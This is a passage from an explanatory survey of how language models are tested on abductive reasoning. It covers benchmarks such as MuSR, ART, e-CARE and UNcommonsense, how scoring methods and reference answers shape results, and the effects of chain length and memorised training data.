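The high scores may also partly reflect memory. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which introduced another detective benchmark, notes that the puzzles come from a public website, so models may have seen some of them in training. Remembering the solutions would be a large advantage, since GPT-4's score more than doubled when it was given them. In WHODUNIT, another benchmark, models name the culprit in published mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie. GPT-4o got 84% right, and replacing the characters' names lowered its score by only one to three points. But a model could still recognize a famous plot with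 different names.

### Murder mysteries built backwards

*MuSR* (Multistep Soft Reasoning; Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the memory problem by generating new stories. It has 756 questions of three kinds. In one kind, the model has to work out who committed a murder from a story of about 1,000 words. In the other two, it has to work out where a person would look for an object or how to assign people to tasks, so these don't test abduction in the strict sense.

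Each murder mystery has two suspects. Sprague and colleagues built the stories backwards from the solution:

1. A program picks one suspect as the murderer and gives that person a means, a motive and an opportunity.
2. It gives the innocent suspect two of these three, plus a suspicious but irrelevant fact, such as belonging to a gang.
3. GPT-4 breaks each fact down into smaller facts that would establish it, then breaks those down in turn. Each breakdown produces two facts for the story and one piece of commonsense that the story will leave out.
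4. A program checks for shortcuts. For example, it rejects a breakdown that uses the word "motive", so that the reader has to infer the motive.
5. GPT-4 writes a chapter about each suspect from the smallest facts, and the program joins the chapters together.

For example, one branch might establish that the gardener had an opportunity by showing that he could get into the study where the victim died. GPT-4 might supply the facts that the study was locked and that he had a key. The unstated commonsense knowledge is that a person with the key to a locked room can get in. At the next level, the story might mention that he watered the plants in every room while the family was away, leaving the reader to infer that he had a key.

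MuSR's detective puzzles are therefore also missing-premise problems. The story's facts and unstated commonsense are together supposed to entail each larger fact, and a fixed rule then identifies the murderer. That rule would be risky outside the benchmark, because a person with a weapon and an opportunity might be guilty even if nobody has found a motive, and gang membership might be real evidence. A reader who weighed the suspects by probability could sometimes disagree with the answer key.

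In practice, people agree with it most of the time. The survey compares people and models as follows:

| Test | Guessing | People (average) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Detective | 24% | 47.0% | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 50% | 92.1% | 68.0% | 60.8% |

After correcting for guessing, people score about 84% on MuSR and 30% on True Detective, probably because True Detective's mysteries were written by people trying to mislead readers, while MuSR's program ensures that the clues lead to the answer. The models don't benefit nearly as much. With the same correction, GPT-5.4 scores about 22% on MuSR and 25% on True Detective.

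However, the survey prompted models to answer immediately. Sprague and colleagues designed the stories to need many steps of reasoning, so the survey's results probably understate what current models can do. Their method can produce new and longer mysteries if models learn to solve the existing ones.

### Causes of real events

The texts in MuSR are artificial, and those in True Detective are fiction. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on real events, called Abductive Event Reasoning, which attracted 122 participants and 518 submissions. Each question describes an event, such as a jump in cryptocurrency prices (an example from SemEval's *Abductive Event Reasoning* page). The system receives several documents and a list of possible causes, and must pick the most plausible direct cause. More than one option can be right.

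Asking for the direct cause makes the task harder. Suppose a rise in interest rates causes a bank to lose a lot of money, the bank announces the loss, its customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses. The rate rise, the announcement and the withdrawals are all part of the explanation, but only the withdrawals are the direct cause. A system could reconstruct the whole chain correctly and still choose the wrong event. The wrong options include background factors like the interest rates, as well as events that are only related to the topic.

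*AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which reached an accuracy of 0.95. The system first uses a graph to find relevant documents, then has a language model reason about the causes, and then corrects answers that are inconsistent with one another. The team also examined the errors of 14 models from seven families and found that models across families tended to leave out parts of a causal chain, prefer the cause closest to the event, and favor causes that stood out.

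These errors suggest that some of the remaining difficulty is in deciding how much of a chain to include. The 0.95 score comes from a system tuned for the competition, so a language model with an ordinary prompt may well do worse. The organizers' overview includes no human score, so it is unclear how often people would agree with the answer key.

### Do longer chains of thought help?

In AbductionBench, accuracy peaks at short chains of thought and falls as they get longer, although longer chains might be expected to help with questions that need more steps. Salimi and colleagues analyzed the chains of Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.6-Luna after another language model had split them into steps. Two of the three models were less accurate with long chains than when answering directly.

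Long questions might simply produce long chains, so Salimi and colleagues also grouped the questions by length. Accuracy still fell within each group:

| Model | Length of question | Shorter chains | Longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Under 1,000 tokens | 78.5% at two steps | 53.1% at eight |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Under 1,000 tokens | 74.2% at six steps | 47.9% at twelve |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Over 2,000 tokens | 85.8% at three to four steps | 33.3% at eight |
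| Gemma-4-31B | Over 2,000 tokens | 88.9% at four steps | 30.4% at eight |

Longer chains of steps sometimes work better than the shortest ones. On short questions, Gemma-4-31B scored 18.4% with one step and 78.6% with six.

A model probably writes more when a question is hard, and hard questions have lower scores anyway. Lower scores after about six steps could therefore reflect harder questions rather than errors that compound with each step, as in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. Grouping questions by length doesn't remove this problem because a short question can also be hard.

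An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, regardless of chain length. It writes short chains for 80 of 100 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones, and long chains for the rest. It would then be correct on 82% of the questions it answers with short chains and 58% of those it answers with long ones.

- Short chains: (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 82%
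- Long chains: (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.5) / 100 = 58%

Accuracy falls by 24 points, although chain length doesn't affect accuracy on any individual question. Salimi and colleagues recognize this problem and describe their result as an association.

A better test would compare long and short chains on the same question. AbductionBench's data would allow a rough version, since each model answered every question three times. The PACS paper gives one such comparison, between two nearly identical chains for a FOLIO problem that end in opposite answers. In the wrong chain, the model adds a step that may be true but doesn't help, and then guesses. The paper takes this as a sign that models reason less reliably as chains grow, but a single problem can't establish that.

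Comparing direct answers with chains of thought avoids the problem, because the model answers the same questions both ways. Chains of thought help most when the model has to connect premises or findings. On ProofWriter, where the model must find facts that would complete a proof, they raised Gemma-4-E2B's score from 15.3% to 52.7%, but on a test of proposing mechanisms in materials science, they lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 76.7% to 64.7%. Writing out the steps seems most useful when they resemble the steps of a proof.

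### Is abduction harder than deduction?

Several studies suggest that language models are worse at abduction than at deduction. Salimi and colleagues' survey combined results from three of them, all from 2025: UniADILR, which tests abduction, deduction and induction in formal logic; RECV, which tests whether models can check claims against evidence; and an evaluation by Xu and colleagues. Across the three, median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. In RECV, models made more errors when the evidence was incomplete and they had to use abduction.

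*Towards LogiGLUE*, a 2023 survey and benchmark by Luo and colleagues, came to the opposite conclusion about abduction, finding that models did best at it, then at deduction, and worst at induction.

The main reason, again, is that "abduction" refers to different tasks. According to Salimi and colleagues' classification, LogiGLUE trains models on its tasks and includes choosing between everyday explanations, as in ART. A model that has learned a dataset's patterns and chooses from only a few options can score highly. RECV uses prompts without training and has the model judge a single claim. Salimi and colleagues describe UniADILR as treating abduction as generating a hypothesis, which is much harder to get right by guessing.

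The choice of dataset alone can decide the result. Even within formal logic, GPT-5.4 got nearly everything right on AbductionRules but did poorly on ProofWriter, so researchers who used only AbductionRules would reach the opposite conclusion about abduction from those who used only ProofWriter. Salimi and colleagues urge caution about their medians because few studies test the same models under the same conditions.

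*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares abduction and deduction more closely, using 216 abductive questions and 216 deductive ones made by swapping the observation and the hypothesis. In one abductive question, the rule is that all things that were in the bag are white, and the observation is that these balls are white. The best explanation is that the balls were in the bag. The deductive version keeps the rule but states that the balls were in the bag, and it follows that they are white.

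Each question has three options: a statement, its negation, and "neither". Random guessing therefore scores 33%. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and each model was tested with and without eight worked examples.

| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, with examples | Deduction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 33.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% |
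| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 72.2% | 28.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.5% | 28.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 53.2% | 75.5% | 84.7% |

Deduction scores were higher in all eight comparisons, but the overall scores don't show where the models failed. In half of the abductive questions, the right answer is that neither statement is a good explanation. For example, the rule might be that everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy, and the observation might be that these cakes were made there. The cakes must then be spicy, but their spiciness doesn't explain why they were made there, so the right answer is "neither".

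Without examples, GPT-4 got none of these 108 "neither" questions right. When one of the statements was a good explanation, it chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 100% on the deductive questions where one of the statements followed. The "neither" questions account for about 22 of the 31 points between its two overall scores. Its main weakness was confusing what follows from an observation with what would explain it.

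The models in this study are now old, and some of their difficulty lay in understanding the task. Worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's score on the "neither" questions from 1% to 63%, which cut the gap between deduction and abduction from 16 points to 9. But GPT-4's abductive score fell by 13 points with the same examples.

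## Writing an explanation instead of choosing one

Most of the questions so far come with a list of answers, so somebody has already thought of the right explanation. Jenny has no such list when she comes home to a mess, so she has to think of the thief herself. Most scholars believe Peirce used "abduction" mainly to mean coming up with an explanation in this way.

A list of options can also give a model part of the explanation before it chooses an answer. In the ART question about Brad and the fountain, both options say that he made a wish, so a model never has to infer that. Such help can improve performance a lot. On detective puzzles, GPT-4 did more than twice as well when it was also given the puzzle author's explanation.

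### Three writing tasks

In ART's writing task, the model gets the two observations without any options and has to write what happened in between. In one story, a man says that his wife had the day off for Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a US public holiday, and that they then had a relaxing evening on the couch.

Bhagavatula and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to do this. It writes one word at a time, so the probability it gives to a hypothesis h with words w₁ to wₙ is

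P(h | O₁, O₂) = P(w₁ | O₁, O₂) × P(w₂ | w₁, O₁, O₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, O₁, O₂).

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the hypotheses crowdworkers wrote. Two versions of the model also received everyday inferences about each observation, generated by COMeT, a model trained on a collection of if-then knowledge. Other crowdworkers then judged whether each generated hypothesis explained the observations.

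| Writer | BLEU | BERTScore | Valid, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.2 | 48.7 | 42.3% |
| GPT-2 with COMeT's inferences as text | 2.3 | 48.5 | 38.3% |
| GPT-2 with COMeT's inferences as numbers | 3.0 | 48.5 | 44.6% |
| People | 8.3 | 53.3 | 96.0% |

BLEU measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with reference answers, and BERTScore compares their meanings using BERT's representations. Neither is much use for judging these explanations. People's explanations were nearly always valid but scored only 8.3 out of 100 on BLEU, because two people rarely explain something in the same words. The best model was about five points behind people on BERTScore, but 51 points behind according to human judges.

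The second dataset, e-CARE, covers everyday causes and effects. In its multiple-choice task, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event from two options. In its writing task, according to Salimi and colleagues, the model receives both the cause and the effect and explains the link between them. In an invented example, Lena leaves a chocolate bar on her dashboard in July and later finds a brown puddle. A good answer would be that chocolate melts below body temperature and that cars get much hotter than that in the sun. Because the cause is given, the task is closer to supplying a missing premise than to working out what happened.

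People can usually tell good explanations from bad ones on e-CARE's questions. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had older language models write an explanation for each of the two options. Two people who saw only the explanations picked the one for the right option 91% of the time. Given the same choice, GPT-3.5 picked correctly between 43% and 61% of the time, depending on which model wrote the explanations.

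In the third task, the model has to explain an outcome that usually wouldn't happen. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) takes many of its unlikely outcomes from the wrong answers in existing multiple-choice tests. In one story, a band starts to perform, the electricity goes off and nobody can see. The outcome is that people danced in the well-lit room, and the model has to write an explanation that would make this outcome likely.

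GPT-4 wrote that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight while the band played on acoustically. A crowdworker wrote, "Suddenly, they found the light switch." Zhao and colleagues describe the first explanation as detailed but less likely to happen, and the second as likely but missing a lot of information. In Bayes's theorem, the flashlight explanation has a low P(h | O₁), and the light switch explanation has a low P(O₂ | h, O₁) because a switch is little help in a power cut. GPT-4 then expanded the crowdworker's idea into an explanation in which the band's manager found the circuit breaker and restored the power, which makes both probabilities fairly high.

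The same thing happened across the dataset. Crowdworkers compared three kinds of explanation with GPT-4's for 500 short-story outcomes and 500 social-situation outcomes. The remaining answers were ties.

| Explanation | Stories: better than GPT-4's | Stories: worse | Social: better | Social: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker's | 19.2% | 42.6% | 30.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4's, improved by GPT-4 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 33.8% | 21.2% |
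| Crowdworker's, improved by GPT-4 | 28.4% | 23.0% | 43.2% | 20.0% |

(With ties, the published figures for crowdworkers' story explanations add up to 110.8%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

The best explanations started with a person's idea, which suggests that people were still better than GPT-4 at thinking of possibilities, while GPT-4 was better at adding detail. But the improved explanations were much longer, averaging 78 tokens, compared with about 22 for the crowdworkers' originals and 26 to 38 for GPT-4's. Some of the preference for them may be a preference for more detail.

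### The gap between choosing and writing

AbductionBench gives current models both forms of ART and e-CARE. On ART, the average score falls from 84.5% when models choose an explanation to 38.2% when they write one. On e-CARE, it falls from 82.8% to 47.5%. (The averages for choosing include Jev, which can't write explanations. Leaving it out changes the ART average by only 0.1 points.)

Part of the gap comes from guessing, which gets half of the two-option questions right but is almost no help in writing an explanation. Corrected for guessing, the scores for choosing an explanation correspond to knowing 69% of the answers on ART and about 66% on e-CARE. The correction shrinks the gap from 46 points to 31 on ART and from 35 to 18 on e-CARE.

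The multiple-choice and written forms of e-CARE also test different things, at least in the original dataset. A model could easily pick a hot car as the reason Lena's chocolate melted and still explain poorly why chocolate melts. The ART comparison is cleaner because both forms require the model to infer what happened between the same kinds of observations.

### Many good answers, one reference

The rest of the gap depends on how AbductionBench scores the answers. The judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, gives each written explanation a 1 if it matches a reference explanation and a 0 if it doesn't. Its instructions allow differences in wording and level of detail, but require a 0 for any answer that names a different cause.

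In the multiple-choice version of the holiday question, the right option is that the couple spent the day bicycling at the lake, and the wrong one is that they didn't have time to do anything. Suppose the bike ride is also the reference for the writing task, and a model writes, "We spent the whole day clearing out the garage." That is a plausible way to spend a public holiday and explains the relaxing evening just as well. But under the instructions it gets 0 because it gives a different cause, as would a long hike. A vaguer answer, such as "We had an active day outdoors", might get 1, because the judge could treat it as the reference with less detail.

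Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 40% of ART's stories have one obvious explanation and that the other 60% have ten equally good ones. A perfect writer would match the reference every time in the first group and one time in ten in the second:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

A score of 46% would then be the best anyone could expect, and the models' 38.2% would be close to it. The human score of 96% doesn't show whether this is true, because the crowdworkers in 2019 judged whether an explanation was valid, not whether it matched a reference. A fair comparison would have the same judge score explanations written by people for the same stories.

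The scores on UNcommonsense also suggest that the references matter. The models average 60.7% on it, even though unlikely events should be harder to explain than ordinary ones. One possible reason is that an unlikely outcome has fewer good explanations, so a model is more likely to match the reference. For example, there are fewer ways for a dark room to become well lit than for someone to get tired on a day off.

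Salimi and colleagues haven't systematically measured the judge's accuracy, but even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would reject the garage explanation. Models are probably worse at writing explanations than at choosing them, but the 46-point gap on ART doesn't reliably measure how much worse.

### When a chain of thought helps with writing

A chain of thought helps on other writing tasks where the model can derive the answer from the evidence, as it does on ProofWriter. On NeuLR, a test of formal logic, it raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3% to 68.0%. On MedCaseReasoning, where the model diagnoses patients from case reports, it raised the same model's score from 23.3% to 42.7%.

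On UNcommonsense, seven of the eight models scored lower with a chain of thought and GPT-5.6-Luna scored the same. The average fell from 63.9% to 57.5%. Some of the drops are only a point or two, which is too small to be meaningful with 50 questions, but Gemma-4-31B fell from 66.0% to 58.0% and Qwen-3.5-2B from 34.7% to 18.7%.

There are at least two possible reasons. A model that reasons at length may produce a strained explanation, like the one with the shooting star reflected in the fountain. Or it may consider several good explanations and choose a less common one, which is less likely to match the reference. In that case, the scores would fall even though the explanations were no worse. AbductionBench's results can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

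The pattern has exceptions. UniADILR's writing task is also formal, but a chain of thought lowered Gemma-4-E4B's score there from 40.0% to 2.7%. The task requires an exact match, so a change in how the model formatted its answers could explain such a large drop. Gemini-3.8-Flash's score on the same task rose from 72.0% to 76.0%.

### Scoring an explanation by its qualities

Explanations can be scored without a reference by measuring the qualities that philosophers look for in an explanation. Dalal and colleagues built IBE-Eval to do this and tested it on 500 questions from e-CARE and 500 from COPA, an older set of questions about everyday causes and effects. For each of the two options, a language model writes an explanation as a series of if-then steps, states the assumption behind each step and adds a summary. IBE-Eval then picks the option whose explanation scores higher.

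In one example, a balloon expanded, and the possible causes are "I blew into it" and "I pricked it". The explanation for the first has two steps. If someone blows into a balloon, it inflates, and if it inflates, it expands. IBE-Eval measures four qualities of an explanation.

Consistency measures whether the steps form a valid proof. GPT-3.5 translates them into a logic program, and a solver checks whether "the balloon expanded" follows from "I blew into it". The score is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A valid proof can still have false steps, so "If someone pricks a balloon, air rushes in, and if air rushes in, it expands" would also score 1.

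Parsimony has two measures, and lower is better for both. Proof depth is the number of rules in the proof, which is two for blowing. Concept drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that aren't in the question. The two steps about blowing add none, since "balloon" is already there. These measures favor simple explanations even when the truth is complicated. If the solver finds no proof, proof depth is recorded as zero, so a failed explanation scores as simpler than any successful one.

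Coherence is how well each "if" supports its "then". A model trained on entailment gives each step a score, E, which is its score for entailment minus its score for contradiction. IBE-Eval takes the average over the n steps:

coherence = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / n.

Because coherence is the average of the step scores, an explanation with a bad step can still score well. If four steps score 0.95 and a fifth scores 0.05, the coherence is 3.85 / 5 = 0.77. This is higher than the coherence of a two-step explanation whose steps both score 0.70, even though the longer explanation depends on a very weak step.

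Uncertainty measures how tentative the writing sounds. Another trained model rates the assumptions and the summary, and words like "might" and "probably" count against an explanation. This rewards confident wording whether or not it is justified, so deleting every "might" from a bad explanation would improve its score.

A simple regression fitted to questions with known answers combines these measures into one score. The ranges below cover explanations written by GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2.

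| Basis for choosing | COPA | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 51–55% | 54% |
| Proof depth alone | 53–67% | 54–66% |
| Concept drift alone | 58–67% | 57–66% |
| Coherence alone | 56–66% | 56–59% |
| Uncertainty alone | 61–70% | 56–60% |
| All of them (IBE-Eval) | 70–77% | 70–74% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 47–63% | 43–61% |
| People | 91–100% | 90–92% |

Judging explanations by consistency alone was barely better than guessing, because the models could write a valid proof for either option. However, the explanations for wrong options were longer and contained more new concepts and more hedging. The full system did clearly better than guessing but far worse than people. The human figures come from only 100 pairs of explanations, judged by members of the research team.

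This somewhat supports Lipton's idea that the qualities of an explanation are a guide to its truth. But the same model wrote both explanations and may already have been able to pick the right option. If it hedged when defending an answer it wouldn't have picked, the uncertainty score would reflect which answer the model favored rather than the quality of the explanation. Dalal and colleagues also point out that IBE-Eval doesn't check facts, so a false explanation can score well. They tested it only on models that are now old, and newer ones may hedge less when they defend a wrong answer.

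### Scoring a set of hypotheses

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, also do without a reference, but they score a whole set of hypotheses at once. Their method suits puzzles in which a hypothesis is a short computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Suppose the observations are that 1 gives 1, 10 gives 1 and 100 gives 1. Three possible hypotheses are:

- The program has memorized these three pairs and does nothing else.
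- It reverses the digits, so 100 becomes 001, or 1.
- It always gives 1.

All three hypotheses pass the first test, consistency, which requires a hypothesis to give the right output for every observation. A benchmark with a single right answer would accept only one of them. If that answer is "reverse the digits", a hidden test might check that 12 gives 21, and "always 1" would fail even though it fits every observation. He et al. estimate that such benchmarks mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses wrong.

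The second measure, generalizability, is the fraction of sampled inputs for which a hypothesis makes a prediction. Of the inputs 10, 12 and 25, the memorized list covers one, and the other two hypotheses cover all three. A prediction counts even if it is wrong or uninteresting. If the inputs could be any real number, "always 1" would be the most general of the three hypotheses, because reversing digits works only on whole numbers.

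The third measure, diversity, is how much the hypotheses in a set disagree. For the same inputs, reversing gives 1, 21 and 52, and "always 1" gives 1, 1 and 1. Together they make five different predictions, one of which they share. GEAR turns this into two numbers:

- γ, the average number of different predictions per input: 5/3 ≈ 1.67.
- β, the share of predictions that two hypotheses don't have in common, averaged over all pairs: 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

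Because γ and β depend only on predictions, two different ideas that predict the same outputs count as one, and ideas that explain nothing can score very well. For example, a model could write ten programs that all hard-code the observations, with the first adding 1 to any other input, the second adding 2, and so on. All ten would be consistent and fully general, and they would disagree about nearly every new input, so γ would be close to its maximum of 10.

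Models often fail the first test. Nine models wrote 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 puzzles, and only 35% were consistent with the observations. Larger models didn't reliably produce more diverse sets of hypotheses. To check whether their scores were predictive, He and colleagues compared pairs of consistent hypotheses on observations that the models hadn't seen. In most settings, the hypothesis with the higher combined score for generality and diversity was more likely to fit those observations, though the advantage shrank as the number of hidden observations grew.

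GEAR hasn't been tried on everyday stories. He and colleagues think it could be, but explanations of those stories are sentences, which a computer can't run as it runs a program. For the couple on the couch, the inputs might be questions, such as whether their bicycles are muddy or their garage is tidy. A bike ride and a day in the garage would give different answers, so including both would make a set of explanations more diverse. A language model would have to work out those answers and decide when two of them mean the same thing, and it could get either wrong.

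An everyday version would also need a measure of plausibility, which GEAR doesn't have. An implausible explanation such as "A bear chased us around the lake all day" would still explain the evening on the couch, answer many questions and differ from what most people would write.

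## What a right answer shows about the reasoning behind it

A model that writes "We spent the day cycling at the lake" has at least stated an explanation, whereas a model that answers "1" has only picked an option. The second model may have compared two explanations, or it may have picked the option that sounded more natural or that had appeared in its training data, and it gets the same credit in each case.

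### Hiding part of the question

In a partial-input test, researchers hide a part of the question that the reasoning should require, such as the story, and measure how far accuracy falls. If a model still does better than guessing, the remaining text must contain clues to the answer.

Bhagavatula and colleagues did this for ART and Huang and colleagues for CosmosQA, both with BERT. For QuAIL, Rogers and colleagues used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. It turned the text, the question and each answer into lists of numbers, then picked the answer whose list was most similar to the list for the text, the question or both. The last column gives an estimate of the share of questions that each system answered without guessing.

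| Dataset | What the system sees | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Hypotheses only | 59.5% | 19% |
| ART | Everything | 68.6% | 37% |
| CosmosQA | Answers only | 40.3% | 20% |
| CosmosQA | Question and answers | 55.9% | 41% |
| CosmosQA | Passage and answers | 64.5% | 53% |
| CosmosQA | Everything | 67.1% | 56% |
| QuAIL | Text and answers | 35.0% | 13% |
| QuAIL | Question and answers | 39.4% | 19% |
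| QuAIL | Everything | 37.2% | 16% |

On CosmosQA, BERT kept almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing when it was tested without the passage. This is surprising, because Huang and colleagues had altered the questions that human checkers could answer without the passage. The 25,000 training questions probably contained clues that BERT learned but the checkers didn't notice.

On QuAIL, the LSTM did no better with the text than without it. But the LSTM was weak at reading comprehension, so we can infer little from this about how BERT reached 55.9% on the same questions.

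A good score on partial input can come from legitimate reasoning. People make wishes with pennies more often than on shooting stars, so a model that picks the penny without seeing the fountain may be using the hypothesis's prior probability, which Bayes's theorem includes in judging an explanation. Picking the longest answer has no such justification, but a partial-input test gives the same credit for a correct answer reached either way.

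A poor score when a model is given only part of a question does not show that the full question requires abduction. For example, "fountain" and "penny" often occur together, so a model given the whole story could match the two words without inferring that Brad threw anything.

The best current models score over 90% on ART, far more than BERT scored when given only the hypotheses. But stronger models might also find more clues in the hypotheses than BERT did, so researchers would have to repeat that hypotheses-only test with current models to know how much the stories contribute to their scores.

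### Fluent options and plausible ones

One of ART's stories begins "We went to the park today" and ends "I love going to the park!" In one option for the middle, it rains on the visitors. In the other, they meet a golden retriever puppy who plays with them. Both options read naturally after the first sentence, but only the puppy plausibly explains the ending.

In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a model this difference without showing it any right answers, because judgments of plausibility are subjective. In an earlier dataset, five people judged whether each of 1,365 explanations was plausible, and they disagreed on 62%.

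Their method, LiPoR, starts with BART, a language model from 2019. Given a beginning x and an explanation z, BART can estimate the probability of the ending y. If the two explanations are equally probable beforehand, Bayes's theorem gives

P(z₁ | x, y) = P(y | x, z₁) / [P(y | x, z₁) + P(y | x, z₂)].

Without further training, BART got 51.0% of ART's questions right by picking the explanation after which it gave the real ending a higher probability. Training it to raise that probability, averaged over the two explanations, increased the score only to 57.4%, because the model can raise the average by making the ending more probable after both explanations.

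For example, suppose the ending has a probability of 0.004 after the puppy and 0.001 after the rain. The average is 0.0025, and the model favors the puppy by 80% to 20%. If training raises both to 0.01, the average quadruples, but the model no longer favors either explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that BART ended up treating the two explanations as about equally good.

LiPoR therefore adds a penalty for indecision. The penalty is proportional to the entropy of the model's probabilities,

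H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂),

which is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for 90% to 10% and 0 for complete certainty. This builds in the assumption that the explanations are mutually exclusive, so that if one is plausible, the other isn't. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 71.6%, and the probability of the puppy rose from 46.5% to 96.1%.

In another story, Neil wants to see the mountains of Asia and ends up loving the mountains in Nepal. Before the penalty, BART slightly preferred the explanation that he had gone to see the Rocky Mountains instead. Zhao and colleagues suspect this was because the explanation repeats the word "mountains". LiPoR preferred the explanation that he had booked a trip online, by 64% to 36%.

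The penalty rewards the model for being certain, whether its explanation is right or wrong. BART's preference for the right explanation therefore presumably comes from what it had learned from ordinary text and from being trained to predict the ending. So a model may have relevant knowledge and still score low, just as it may score high by using a shortcut.

Some of the gain also depends on how crowdworkers built the questions. LiPoR seems to work only when people have deliberately made one explanation in each pair good and the other bad. When GPT-3 wrote the training explanations instead, LiPoR scored only 57.5% on ART, lower than the 67.5% that GPT-3 scored without any training on the task.

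Treating the explanations as equally probable beforehand can also lead to the wrong answer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, happy whistling had a probability of 0.4 after a shooting star and 0.2 after a penny. With equal priors, the shooting star would be the more probable explanation, by 67% to 33%, although it is far less likely to happen.

The assumption that the explanations are mutually exclusive can also be false. In one story, Mike doesn't study for a test and the teacher is very disappointed. The two options are that Mike was normally a good student and that everyone except Mike failed. Either would explain the disappointment, and they could both be true. LiPoR assigned each a probability of 50%, while RoBERTa, which was trained on the correct answers, assigned 100% to the first. RoBERTa scored higher overall, at 85.6%, but nothing in this story rules out the second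 option.

### Questions that models may have seen before

ART, CosmosQA, QuAIL and FOLIO are all public, so models may have seen their questions during training. Some models were deliberately trained on such datasets. The training data for T0, a 2021 model trained on many public datasets to follow instructions, included the training questions of both CosmosQA and QuAIL. Developers of the newest models seldom publish their training data, and Jev's documentation doesn't describe it. Most current scores therefore come with little direct evidence about whether the model had seen the test questions.

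QuAIL allows an indirect check of whether a model is answering from memory. Rogers and colleagues point out that the events in its news stories, and to some extent its blogs, may be described elsewhere on the web, unlike those in its fiction and personal stories. If a model does much better on the news, it may be remembering the events rather than relying on the passage. This comparison wouldn't show whether the model had memorized the questions.

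Rewording a benchmark's questions can help show whether a model memorized the originals, but the results are ambiguous because a model that relied on superficial clues can also lose accuracy. For example, BERT lost 17 points on QuAIL's reworded questions even though the dataset was too new for BERT to have memorized the originals from the web.

We can estimate how many answers a model would have to remember to explain a high score. If it remembers the answers to a share r of the questions and gets a share s of the rest right, its score is r + (1 − r)s. A model that would otherwise score 80% on ART would have to remember 70% of the answers to reach 94% through memory alone, so remembering only a few would explain little of the improvement.

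### Is the written reasoning sound?

When a model writes a chain of thought, people can check whether its argument supports the answer. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* reports such a check on altered FOLIO problems that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. The researchers judged the reasoning sound 72% of the time with a plain chain of thought and 85% of the time with ARGOS.

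With one plain chain of thought per problem, Llama 3 8B got 68% of the answers right. About 49% of all problems therefore had a right answer with sound reasoning (0.68 × 0.72), and about 19% had a right answer with faulty reasoning. If all the wrong answers also came from faulty reasoning, then faulty chains led to the right answer about 37% of the time:

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.32) ≈ 0.37.

This isn't surprising for true/false questions, where two mistakes can cancel out and a guess is right half the time.

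The comparison with ARGOS is less certain because the two percentages come from partly different tests. When the language model's vote decided the answer, the reviewers read one of its reasoning chains. When the solver decided it, they checked only whether the added rules were correct, since the solver makes no mistakes in deduction. The paper also doesn't report how many chains were reviewed. If the reviewers checked every correct answer to the 108 problems, the difference between 72% and 85% would barely be statistically significant at the customary 5% level.

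The paper calls a sound chain "faithful", but researchers often use that word for a chain that reflects how the model reached its answer. A chain can be sound without being faithful in this sense. A model might choose the penny because "penny" often appears near "fountain", then write a good argument about people who throw coins and make wishes. To detect this, researchers would have to intervene on the chain rather than just read it, for example by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

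### What right and wrong chains have in common

AbductionBench includes a larger comparison. Salimi and colleagues had a judge model rate the chains of thought of Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.6-Luna on several scales from 0 to 1. These are the averages for chains that ended in right and wrong answers:

| Measure | Right | Wrong | Depends on the answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that help reach the right answer | 0.72 | 0.19 | Yes |
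| Share of steps that consider the right hypothesis | 0.36 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Share of the evidence used | 0.72 | 0.61 | No |
| Thoroughness in comparing hypotheses | 0.62 | 0.52 | No |
| Reasoning from evidence to explanation | 0.70 | 0.69 | No |
| Share of steps that use outside knowledge | 0.44 | 0.45 | No |
| How late the final answer first appears | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

The biggest differences are in the first two rows, which partly measure whether the answer was right. For example, a chain whose five steps all argue that Mary Thornton stole the school's autographed base would score 1 on both measures if the answer key named Mary, but 0 on both if it named the coach.

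The differences in evidence and comparison don't have this problem. Salimi and colleagues take them as a sign that successful abduction depends on using the evidence to keep the right candidates and tell them apart. But easy questions could also produce these differences. On a short question, a model has fewer facts to cover and may have fewer hypotheses to compare, so it could use a larger share of the evidence and be right more often without one causing the other.

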